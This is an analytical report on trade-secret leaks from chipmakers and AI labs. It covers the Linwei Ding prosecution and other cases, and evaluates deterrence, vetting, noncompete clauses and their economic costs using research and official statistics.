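Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. The Wire China has reconstructed his case from the trial. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and the same month he began uploading Google's files to a personal account. He accepted Rongshu's offer to become its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which promised investors a system for linking thousands of AI chips. He remained a Google employee throughout and did not tell Google about either role.

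The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Ding violated his employment agreement and Google's code of conduct. Because these rules depended on Ding to report himself, they gave Google no information while he was copying, though they may have made it easier to discipline him later.

He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them. Pasting removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive material. The software also had to sort through the roughly six million uploads and downloads that Google recorded each day.

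In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about its employees, so security staff thought he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, then signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case, though Ding had by then uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

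Google could have disproved his answers. Ding had registered Zhisuan in October, and MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that backed him, had published a profile of him as the company's founder about two weeks before the call. A search for his name in Chinese might have found the profile. Ding was also in China during the call, and his laptop was connecting from there, while an intern swiped his badge at the office to make him appear to be in California. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for each other, so checking for every mismatch between badge and laptop locations would have flagged many people who were just at home. Checking only for laptops in another country would have flagged far fewer.

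Ding resigned on December 26. Within days, somebody outside Google told its security team about his presentation to investors in Beijing, and about an hour later the company cut off his access. Investigators then used Google's logs, which had not triggered an alert in time, to find out what he had uploaded and when. The company went to the FBI on January 5, 2024. Agents searched his home the next day, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

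At trial, the defence argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to be trade secrets. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone. The jury still convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

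In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't establish that intent or knowledge (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported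 that Ding was appealing.

Chen Li-ming's sentence in Taiwan was ten times as long as Ding's, although the TSMC secrets went to a company from a friendly country. One reason is that Taiwan's law gives extra protection to listed technologies, while the American espionage charge depends on whom the thief meant to help. Chen Li-ming also passed his material on, and nobody proved that Ding did.

In October 2026 the US government also sanctioned companies around Ding, namely Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in them. This is hard to reconcile with the trial, where prosecutors had portrayed MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding deceived. They said he had invented an email account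 for a Google vice-president to give himself a reference.

### Moves between American firms

Noncompete clauses are mostly void in California, so a lab there that loses a researcher to a rival has to rely on confidentiality duties and the threat of a lawsuit.

xAI used both against its former engineer Xuechen Li. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, it alleged that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files, all within a short period that summer. It also said that Li had admitted taking files at a meeting on August 14. If that account is right, xAI found the copying within weeks, much faster than TSMC or Google did. But it comes from a company suing its former employee and is not a court's finding.

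xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that its rival had hired several employees to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied wanting other labs' trade secrets. The judge dismissed the claims, for the reasons given earlier. That doesn't establish that nothing leaked. It means that xAI's claims against OpenAI were too weak to go forward, which is a different question from what its engineers took or remembered.

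In an older dispute over self-driving cars, Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving project in January 2016, and Uber bought his new company later that year. Google's sister company Waymo alleged that he had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. Waymo got an important clue in December 2016, when a parts supplier accidentally copied it into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like one of Waymo's own. Logs of the downloads already existed, but their importance became clear only after that email.

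Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (Rosenblatt, 2020) reports that prosecutors had wanted a prison term as a deterrent. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of his prison term.

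Levandowski's guilty plea established that he stole one trade secret, but not the other 32 counts or everything Waymo had alleged about Uber, which settled the civil case in 2018.

### Why caught leaks are a biased sample

Every leak described here that led to a prison sentence left evidence, such as a photograph, a PowerPoint file or a folder of PDFs. An etch engineer who remembers the right pressure range and mentions it at a new job leaves no such evidence. When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge wasn't once a person had left the job. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if he had taken only what he could remember.

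If copying files is easier to detect than leaking from memory, known cases will overstate the share of leaks that involve copied files. Suppose that 100 leaks take place, half through copied files and half through memory, and that companies discover 20% of the first kind but only 2% of the second. They would catch ten people who copied files and one who relied on memory, so copied files would account for about 90% of known leaks but only half of all leaks. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

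Careless people are also overrepresented in court cases. Ding advertised his Google experience from a stage in Beijing, and Kim kept photographs that should never have been taken. A more careful thief would be less likely to appear in court, as would one who had already reached a country that won't extradite. In the CXMT case, Park allegedly supplied the most valuable material, but Jeon, who handled equipment budgets, received a prison sentence.

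For the same reason, the discovery times in the table are probably shorter than is typical. They include only leaks that somebody has already found. A leak that began in 2023 and is found in 2031 will have a discovery time of eight years, but it isn't in the table yet.

Vetting, side-job reporting and noncompete clauses may still work, even though they didn't reveal the leaks in these cases. An applicant whom a lab turned away, or an engineer who declared a consulting offer and then declined it, would never appear in a trade secret trial. The cases do support the narrower conclusions that a declaration nobody checks won't expose a determined liar, and that access logs can be valuable evidence even when they fail to alert anyone to a leak.

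Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The trial didn't show how many honest Google employees had uploads and badge records like Ding's. Google could find out by running the same checks on old logs and counting the people flagged. If five employees a year had their badges used in California while their laptops were abroad, a security team could call all of them, but with 5,000 it would need some other reason to single out Ding.

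## Do the rules deter leaks?

Trials can't show how many leaks the rules prevented, so the evidence on deterrence is mostly indirect. It comes from economic theory, research on other crimes, official case counts and studies of convicted spies.

### The simple model

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968. Under the simplest version, a person leaks if the gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that would follow.

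Suppose a recruiter offers a process engineer $500,000 for a recipe. Being caught would cost her $4 million, counting lost earnings, legal bills and time in prison. The table shows her expected loss under different assumptions.

| Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does the leak pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| 5% | $8 million | $400,000 | Yes |
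| 10% | $4 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| 5% | $12 million | $600,000 | No |
| 15% | $4 million | $600,000 | No |

In this model, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught. Doubling the penalty is much cheaper for a government because it only requires amending a statute, while catching twice as many people takes investigators, laboratories and years of work. That helps explain why legislatures so often respond to a leak with longer sentences.

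Deterrence depends on how likely an engineer thinks she is to be caught, which may be far from the actual likelihood. A company that quietly improves its monitoring will catch more people but won't deter anyone until employees hear about it.

### Why detection matters more than the sentence

In *Deterrence*, a review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research arm, calls that certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

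One explanation is that an arrest harms a person even if no prison sentence follows. Family and friends may disapprove, and the person may lose a job and social standing. Suppose an arrest would end the engineer's career, costing her $3 million, and a prison sentence would cost her another $5 million, but only one arrest in five leads to prison. Her average loss if caught is then $3 million plus a fifth of $5 million, or $4 million as before.

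If the legislature doubles the sentence, her average loss if caught rises to $5 million. With a 5% chance of being caught, her expected loss rises from $200,000 to $250,000. If the police instead double the chance of catching her, her expected loss rises to $400,000. Better detection has a larger effect because it makes every part of the loss more likely, while a longer sentence adds to her loss only if she goes to prison.

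Nagin relies on five studies that he considers convincing. Lee and McCrary examined individual crime histories in Florida, where punishments become much harsher at 18, and found hardly any drop in offending at that age. Hjalmarsson found that young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by about five percentage points when they reached adulthood, but found no convincing sign that they changed their behaviour. Raphael and Ludwig found that much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.

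More severe punishment did reduce arrests in California. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two convictions under the state's "three strikes" law with similar people who had narrowly avoided a second. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two convictions, who faced 25 years or more for another serious crime, although the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In the fifth study, a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines.

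Nagin infers that the first months of punishment deter much more than the last years. Lengthening an already long sentence has a small deterrent effect, possibly none. Durlauf and Nagin suggest moving money from prisons to policing, though they call their conclusions tentative.

Researchers are less sure about the speed of punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin points out that speed is hard to measure and that its effect is unclear even in theory, because some people would prefer to get a prison sentence over with.

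### Do engineers respond in the same way?

Most of these studies concern teenagers or people with criminal records, who may have little in common with well-paid chip engineers. Engineers have more to lose from an arrest, so the certainty of being caught might matter even more to them. They may also plan a leak for months, which gives them time to look up the prison sentence.

Some research on office workers does suggest that severe penalties deter misuse. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies and found that the perceived severity of sanctions reduced their intention to misuse company systems more than the perceived certainty did. Awareness of computer monitoring, security policies and training also helped. But the respondents were answering questions about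 hypothetical situations, and most of the misuse was far less serious than selling a DRAM process.

Recruiters can also offset the risk of punishment by offering more money. CXMT reportedly guaranteed some Samsung engineers about $2 million. If an engineer stood to lose $4 million by being caught, the chance of being caught would have to reach 50% for the expected loss to equal that sum. An engineer who moves to a country that won't extradite may face almost no chance of arrest, so a longer sentence at home would do little to deter them.

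Better detection may also change how people leak. If a firm gets better at spotting copied files, a careful engineer will memorise what she can instead. The firm will see fewer suspicious downloads and may conclude that leaks have fallen. Some leaks probably will have stopped, since few people can memorise 600 process steps, but a short list of good etch settings would still get out.

The finding about certainty probably applies to experts who want to keep living and working in the same country, but it is much less likely to apply to those who have already decided to leave for good.

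### Heavier penalties in Taiwan and South Korea

Both governments have relied heavily on severe penalties. Taiwan's 2022 amendment to its National Security Act set a prison term of five to 12 years and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3.2 million) for stealing a listed technology's trade secrets on behalf of a foreign or hostile power. Taking such secrets for use outside Taiwan carries three to 10 years in prison. Under the ordinary trade secrets law, theft for use abroad carries one to 10 years.

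South Korea has changed its rules several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | For some offences, prosecutors no longer have to prove that the person meant to profit or cause harm |
| 2024 | Recommended maximum sentence for leaking national core technology abroad rises to 18 years |
| July 2025 | Maximum fine for leaking it abroad rises from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million) |
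| September 2026 | A wider espionage offence carries three to 30 years |

Unlike the rest, the 2023 change makes a conviction more likely. Shin & Kim explain that South Korea's Supreme Court had refused to infer a wrongful purpose merely because people knew they were leaking protected technology. After the amendment, that knowledge is enough. According to Asia Economy's *Fines Up to 6.5 Billion Won for Overseas Leakage*, the 2025 package extended the same approach, made brokers criminally liable and raised the limit on civil damages from three to five times the loss.

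The espionage law carries the heaviest maximum penalty but may apply to few leaks. Moon (2026) explains in *Beyond North Korea, Seoul’s spy law targets tech theft* that prosecutors must show the information was a state secret and the person acted in connection with a foreign country or an equivalent organisation. A national core technology isn't automatically a state secret, and the law doesn't expressly mention private foreign companies. The law therefore might not cover an engineer recruited by a commercial chipmaker.

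### What South Korea's case counts show

South Korea publishes more figures than most countries. *기술유출범죄 5년새 최대…실형 27명 ‘솜방망이’* (최, 2026) reports Justice Ministry data that a lawmaker's office obtained. The table combines the people prosecutors charged in custody with those they charged without detention.

| Year | People in cases that prosecutors handled | People charged | Prison terms at first trial | Share of first-trial rulings |
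|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,043 | 110 | 15 | 10% |
| 2022 | 890 | 83 | 10 | 11% |
| 2023 | 858 | 108 | 31 | 28% |
| 2024 | 966 | 176 | 33 | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,189 | 203 | 27 | 19% |
| January–June 2026 | 449 | 69 | 15 | 25% |

Between 2021 and 2025, the number of people in these cases rose by 14%, while the number charged rose by 85%. Prison remained uncommon. In 2025, judges sent 27 people to prison and gave 73 suspended sentences. Prosecutors dropped cases against 255 people that year for lack of evidence of a crime, up from 206 in 2021.

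The share of people going to prison peaked in 2023, before the tougher sentencing guideline, and fell in the next two years. The fall doesn't show that judges ignored the guideline, because the guideline concerns national core technology taken abroad. Only eight of the 179 cases police uncovered in 2025 involved any national core technology, according to Financial News' *Police Crack Down on Technology Leaks Threatening National Security* (2026).

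A rise in cases can mean more leaking or better detection. Imagine that the police find 20 leaks one year and 30 the next:

| | Actual leaks | Share found | Leaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Next year, if leaking rose | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Next year, if only detection improved | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Next year, if leaking fell but detection doubled | 75 | 40% | 30 |

The official count is 30 in all three versions of the second year, even though leaking rises by half in one and falls by a quarter in another.

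Increased detection probably explains much of South Korea's recent rise in leak cases. The police uncovered 123 cases in 2024 and 179 in 2025. The 2024 figure was typical. Lee's *Police Launch Special Crackdown on 'Industrial Technology Overseas Leakage Offenders'* reports 618 cases over the five years to 2020, or about 124 a year. The increase came in 2025, when the police began a 100-day operation against overseas leaks two days after the higher fine took effect.

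Most of the overseas cases in 2025 also came to light after the police began looking harder. The police had found eight by June, compared with 27 in the whole of 2024, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). They then reported 33 cases from the 100-day operation. The breakdown by country also adds up to 33, so this may be the total for the year, but even then 25 of the cases would have been found after the June count.

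Arrests under South Korea's unfair competition and trade secrets law followed a similar pattern. Financial News' *Trademark Theft and Technology Leaks Becoming Routine* (2026) reports 303 people caught in 2020, 163 in 2024 and 251 in 2025. These totals include trademark offences, so they are a less precise measure of leaks.

The National Intelligence Service's count has been steadier. The agency detected 17 overseas leaks in 2020 and 23 in both 2023 and 2024, Asia Economy reports. From 2021 to 2025 it found 107, 40 of them involving chips, according to The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). 서울신문's *“中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다…핵심 기술도 뚫려* (2026) notes that about 20 leaks a year continued despite tougher punishment. The steady count is a fair reason to doubt the penalties, but it doesn't prove that they failed. The agency might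 be finding a larger share of a smaller number of leaks, or might only have enough staff to pursue about 20 cases a year.

All these figures are even harder to use because they count cases by the year officials detected or handled them, which can be long after the leak. Investigators took about six years to find the Samsung recipe at CXMT. The July 2025 penalties couldn't have deterred someone who leaked in 2020 and was charged in 2025. To test those penalties, researchers would need figures by the year of the leak, and they would have to wait until around 2030 for many of the leaks to be detected.

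### Taiwan's short record

The first convictions under Taiwan's heavier penalties came in April 2026, when the court sentenced the four engineers in the TSMC case (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). Chen Li-ming had started asking for files in August 2023, four months before the government listed the technology, and kept going for about 18 months afterwards. The threat of heavier penalties clearly didn't stop him, but he might not have known that they applied, and they might have stopped other people.

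In July 2026 prosecutors charged a TSMC deputy manager in the first case involving core-technology secrets allegedly meant for China, and asked for seven years in prison, according to 中央社's *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 檢方起訴求刑7年* (2026). Two prosecutions are too few to show a trend.

Broader case counts are of little help in judging whether the rules deter leaks. SETN reports 67 trade secret cases involving China and technology companies over about six years, but doesn't say how many came before the 2022 amendment. TIPO, Taiwan's intellectual property office, lists 73 cases in 2023 and 76 in 2024, but these totals combine all kinds of infringement.

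The TSMC sentences illustrate an inexpensive way to raise the chance of detection. Chen Li-ming got a lower sentence partly because he identified Chen Wei-chieh as another participant. Wu and Ko also got reductions for confessing and obtaining TSMC's forgiveness. Joining a leak becomes riskier if engineers know that an accomplice can get a shorter sentence by naming them. A long maximum sentence helps because it gives the court more room to offer a reduction.

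### What convicted spies had in common

The US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has tracked American spies for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the center's database of 209 people. Most were convicted, and there was clear evidence against the rest. Two-thirds held a security clearance when they began spying.

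| When they began | People | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 (75%) | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 (68%) | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 (55%) | 29 | 1 |

Some of the 62 people without a clearance had held one before. Ten relied on their memory of classified information, and two had kept classified material after losing access. Including these 12, investigators had once approved about 150 of the 209. Another 22 had an accomplice with current or past access.

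Most spies would hold clearances even if vetting worked very well, because people with clearances are the ones who can reach classified secrets, so these numbers don't show that vetting is useless. About four million Americans hold clearances, and only 37 of them are known to have started spying between 1990 and 2015. The database also can't include would-be spies whom investigators turned away. A fair test would compare people who barely passed vetting with similar people who barely failed, but those who failed never got the same opportunity to leak.

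The database is more informative about when people turn. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 34 were at least 40 years old and only 11 were under 30. Many had presumably gone through their first checks long before, although some people get their first clearance at 50. The common motives can also develop during a career. Money was a motive for 28% of this group and divided loyalties for 22%, and resentment and a wish to please someone came next.

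Benjamin Bishop fits that description. He was a 59-year-old defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information. Investigators couldn't have found the relationship when he first got his clearance because it hadn't started yet. The rules required him to report it, but on the form he changed her name to a man's.

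Vetting also missed people who had bad intentions from the start. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, which gave him a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one. Ana Montes trained in Cuba in 1985, where she practiced taking polygraph tests, and later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba.

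Continuous checks can catch changes that happen after entry, but their record is mixed. Montes spied for 17 years and Myers for about three decades, although both were subject to periodic reinvestigation. Automated searches of debts and arrests would probably have missed them too.

The database also gives reason to doubt the simple model. Among the spies who began after 1990, 68% received no payment and 60% were volunteers. A fine can't cancel out the gain for someone who acts from loyalty or resentment, because that gain isn't money. Engineers who leak for a higher salary may respond better to penalties than these spies did.

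Most of the 209 passed defence secrets to foreign governments, so they are only partly comparable to chip engineers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, looked more widely and identified 1,485 state and commercial spies on US soil between 1990 and 2019. PERSEREC's newer cases are closer to industry than its older ones, since prosecutors increasingly treat economic espionage and export violations as related crimes. That is one reason the share with no clearance rose from 18% to 43%.

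### Studies that measure knowledge leaving firms

The ideal study would compare the number of leaks before and after a rule changed, in places that were otherwise alike. Most leaks stay hidden, so researchers have used substitutes such as patents and lawsuits.

In *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) tracked inventors who changed companies in the US chip industry and used patent citations to estimate how much the new employer drew on the old employer's knowledge. When inventors left a firm known for suing over patents, their new employers seemed to draw less on its knowledge, especially if they were start-ups.

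This evidence is useful because it concerns the relevant industry and measures the movement of knowledge as well as people. Its main weakness is that a company worried about being sued might keep using the knowledge but stop citing the former employer's patents. Firms that sue often may also differ in other ways, such as having technology that is harder to copy. Because patents are public, the study can't directly measure what happens to secrets.

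Lawsuits are an even rougher measure. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies bring civil trade secret claims in federal court. *The DTSA at One* (Levine and Seaman, 2018) examined nearly 500 cases that companies filed under the act in its first year. It describes who sued and what they claimed, but it can't show whether theft changed. Many of the companies could have sued in state court anyway, and a stronger law can increase lawsuits while reducing thefts.

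The effect of noncompete clauses on leaks is similarly hard to measure. If a state bans the clauses, employers may file more trade secret suits because they can no longer bring the easier claim that a worker broke a noncompete. Suits could therefore rise after a ban even if leaks did not.

Evidence on company insider-threat programmes is weaker still. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 *Cost of Insider Risks* report, sponsored by the security vendor DTEX, put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, down from 86 in the previous edition. The survey had no comparison group of similar firms without a programme. Most of the incidents involved carelessness, and faster containment doesn't mean that fewer people tried to steal something.

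### Ranking the rules by evidence

Only longer prison sentences have come close to being tested and found ineffective, and that evidence comes from ordinary crime. A rule that researchers haven't managed to test may still deter leaks. The table lists the measures from best to least supported.

| Measure | Evidence that it deters leaks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the chance of being caught, through access logs and checks after hiring | Strong for ordinary crime; some survey evidence from offices | A direct count of leaks at chip firms or AI labs |
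| Threat of lawsuits | One chip-industry study finds less knowledge moving | A measure of secrets, as opposed to patents |
| Vetting before access | Can expose false identities; most known US spies had passed it | What rejected applicants would have done |
| Noncompete clauses | Plausible, since they delay moves | A study that separates fewer leaks from fewer job changes |
| Side-employment reporting | Individual cases show that liars evade it | How many honest people it leads to refuse an offer |
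| Travel permits and exit controls | None beyond official assurances | Figures on refusals and later leaks |
| Adding years to long sentences | Little or no effect in most studies of ordinary crime | A test on well-paid experts |

Governments still need punishment, and the bottom row doesn't suggest otherwise. Nagin's argument is about adding to sentences that are already substantial, and monitoring deters nobody if being caught has no consequences. The rules also work together, since a reporting rule that is weak by itself can make detection easier by giving investigators something to check.

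Logs should rank first, though with some caution, because Google's logs didn't deter Linwei Ding. Logs will deter only employees who believe somebody reads them.

### Tests that governments and firms could run

Researchers could test Taiwan's travel rule by using its 50% funding threshold. Engineers on projects just above the threshold probably resemble those just below it, so researchers could compare how many in each group later worked for a Chinese company. If the numbers were about the same, the permit would probably not be preventing much recruitment. The government already has the names and funding shares of engineers above the threshold, but it would have to collect the same information about those below it. It would also have to check that agencies hadn't adjusted budgets to keep projects under the threshold.

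Researchers could also study the effect of Washington State's ban on noncompete clauses, which starts in June 2027, by comparing trade secret suits there with suits in states whose law hasn't changed. They should count only suits in which forensic evidence shows that someone copied files, to avoid mistaking legal tactics for leaks.

A large company could run an experiment by itself by reviewing the downloads of all departing engineers but telling only a randomly chosen half of its engineers about the reviews, well in advance. If the informed half copied less, the difference would show the effect of expecting to be caught. The company would have to measure something more common than leaks, such as sending work files to a personal account before leaving. With 10,000 engineers and one leaker in every thousand, each half would contain about five leakers, and a drop from five to two or three could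 easily be luck. If 5% of engineers normally sent themselves work files, each half would include about 250 of them once everyone had left, and a fall to 125 would be hard to explain by chance.

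## What the rules cost

A rule that prevents some leaks may still do more harm than good. Researchers know more about the costs of noncompete clauses than about those of the other rules, because American states changed their laws at different times and economists could compare the results. The evidence on vetting, reporting duties and travel limits comes mostly from surveys, migration figures and court cases.

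### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan banned noncompete clauses in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed a general reform of competition law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of noncompetes among the bill's motives in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. A lawyer who practised in Michigan at the time also told them that the repeal was unintended.

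States usually change noncompete laws for reasons that may also affect how often workers switch jobs, such as lobbying by employers who are losing staff. An accidental change avoids that problem, so it is closer to a random experiment.

The researchers used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in ten other states that didn't enforce noncompete clauses. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After the repeal, the rate of job changes in Michigan, excluding the car industry, fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. This relative fall occurred because job changes levelled off in Michigan in the 1980s while they kept rising elsewhere.

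Specialists lost the most mobility. Mobility was another 12.4% lower for inventors whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a single field. A general programmer under a noncompete clause can find work in an unrelated industry, but a speech-recognition scientist's other potential employers are mostly rivals of the current one. Etch engineers and lithographers face the same problem, so the average figure probably understates the effect on the people governments most want to cover.

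*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that Michigan's technical workers became more likely to switch industries than similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less, which suggests that their old skills were less useful in the new job. A chip engineer who works in another industry until her noncompete expires has little opportunity to leak what she knows, but her training also goes largely unused.

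Hawaii banned noncompete clauses for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated that the ban raised job changes by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

### Job-hopping in Silicon Valley

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce noncompetes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this idea in *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2005), using a monthly government survey of whether people still have the same employer. They looked at college-educated men in 20 cities with large information-technology industries between 1994 and 2001.

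In an average month, 1.95% of men in the computer industry changed employers. Living in Silicon Valley added 0.8 percentage points to that rate, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for living in California, which added 1.1 points. Computer workers in Los Angeles changed jobs about as often as those in San Jose, so the cause seems to be something the whole state shares, such as its law.

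Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the same law covered them. Fallick and colleagues explain this with a model in which several computer makers each try a different design for a component, and the firm with the best design then has to hire quickly from the others. Job-hopping helps good designs spread but gives firms less reason to invest in their workers' knowledge, because part of the return goes to the next employer.

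In the model, adding another component maker to the cluster raises output only if workers who move keep a large enough share of the value they create in the new job. With *g* competing makers, that share must exceed (*g* − 1)/(3*g* − 1), which is 20% for two makers, 31% for ten, and always less than a third.

AI research seems to fit these conditions well. Labs try many uncertain methods at once, and well-known researchers can bargain for a large share of what they produce. A chip process fits less well because its hundreds of steps have to work together, so a rival can't simply adopt the best one. The case for free movement may therefore be stronger at frontier labs than in chip factories. The survey can't show whether this is true, and the researchers warned that local culture might explain some of California's job-hopping.

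### More investment, fewer patents

Employers argue that they will spend more on research and training if staff can't take the results to a rival. Good evidence supports this. Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn career histories to study what happened when states made noncompetes easier to enforce. Fewer people left their jobs, and established knowledge-intensive firms invested more in physical capital. Chicago Booth, describing an earlier version of her study, put the increase at $6,000 for every $100,000 of net capital, and at $10,000 for companies with many skilled employees. But fewer new firms entered the same industries.

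A 2019 study by the economist Evan Starr also found that moving from no noncompete enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training and about 4% lower wages. Workers apparently couldn't use the extra training to get better pay.

The extra spending doesn't seem to produce more inventions. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) examined every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014 and counted patents, giving more weight to those cited more often by later patents. An average tightening of the law cut a state's patenting by 16–18%, an effect that grew over time and lasted at least ten years. In their data, firms' intangible investment, which includes research, rose while physical investment didn't change. That differs from Jeffers' result, but in both studies established firms invested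 more.

Johnson and colleagues think patenting fell because fewer inventors moved and carried knowledge with them. The drop was twice as large for patents that drew on other American firms' work as for patents that didn't, and the technical fields where mobility fell most also lost the most patents.

The fall in patenting seems to reflect a real loss of innovation, rather than more secrecy or a shift of work to other states. Firms that worried less about losing staff might have kept more inventions secret, but patenting also fell among makers of drugs and medical devices, who patent nearly everything because rivals can copy a product by taking it apart. Patenting also fell nationally in technical fields concentrated in the stricter states, which would not have happened if inventors had simply done the same work elsewhere. The estimates imply that if every state tightened its law by an average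 amount, patenting would fall by 23%.

In a separate study, *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) estimated the loss from an average tightening at 13%. In the revised version, *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, they add that the loss was larger for the most novel patents.

These percentages don't apply directly to a frontier lab. Much of what labs and chipmakers know never appears in a patent, and the studies cover laws that affect a whole state's workforce. A noncompete for 50 people at one company would block far fewer moves, but those 50 might be the people whose moves spread the most knowledge, which is also why their employer would want to stop them.

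Shi (2023), in *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts*, weighed the investment that noncompetes encourage against the mobility they restrict. In her model, employers use noncompetes to make the next employer pay for a worker's release, and they demand more than is good for the economy as a whole. When she applied the model to managers' contracts, the best policy was close to a ban. The investment argument therefore looks too weak to justify an exception for sensitive know-how, so a government that wants one needs a security reason.

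Banning noncompetes also doesn't appear to increase trade secret litigation. *Can You Keep a Secret?* found that firms filed fewer trade secret claims in the long run after states banned the clauses, even though workers changed jobs more often. This is evidence against the prediction that companies would sue over secrets instead, though filings don't measure how often secrets leak.

Trade secret law could discourage hiring if judges read it broadly. Nathan and colleagues explain that the judge who dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI gave this as a reason for requiring evidence that the new employer used the secrets. Otherwise, a company could be liable whenever it hired someone who had taken files from their last job, even if the company didn't know about it.

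### Who comes to America and who leaves

Noncompetes affect where people work within a country, while vetting, nationality rules and travel limits can also affect which country they choose. The United States could lose many researchers this way because so many of them come from abroad. In July 2023, Just Security put the share of leading AI researchers who were foreign-born or foreign-educated at roughly 70%. In March 2026, The Economist published an analysis of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. About 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States.

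Conference papers may exaggerate the share, because Chinese academics need them for promotion while American companies are publishing less. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff, had a Chinese degree. All 11 researchers whom Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

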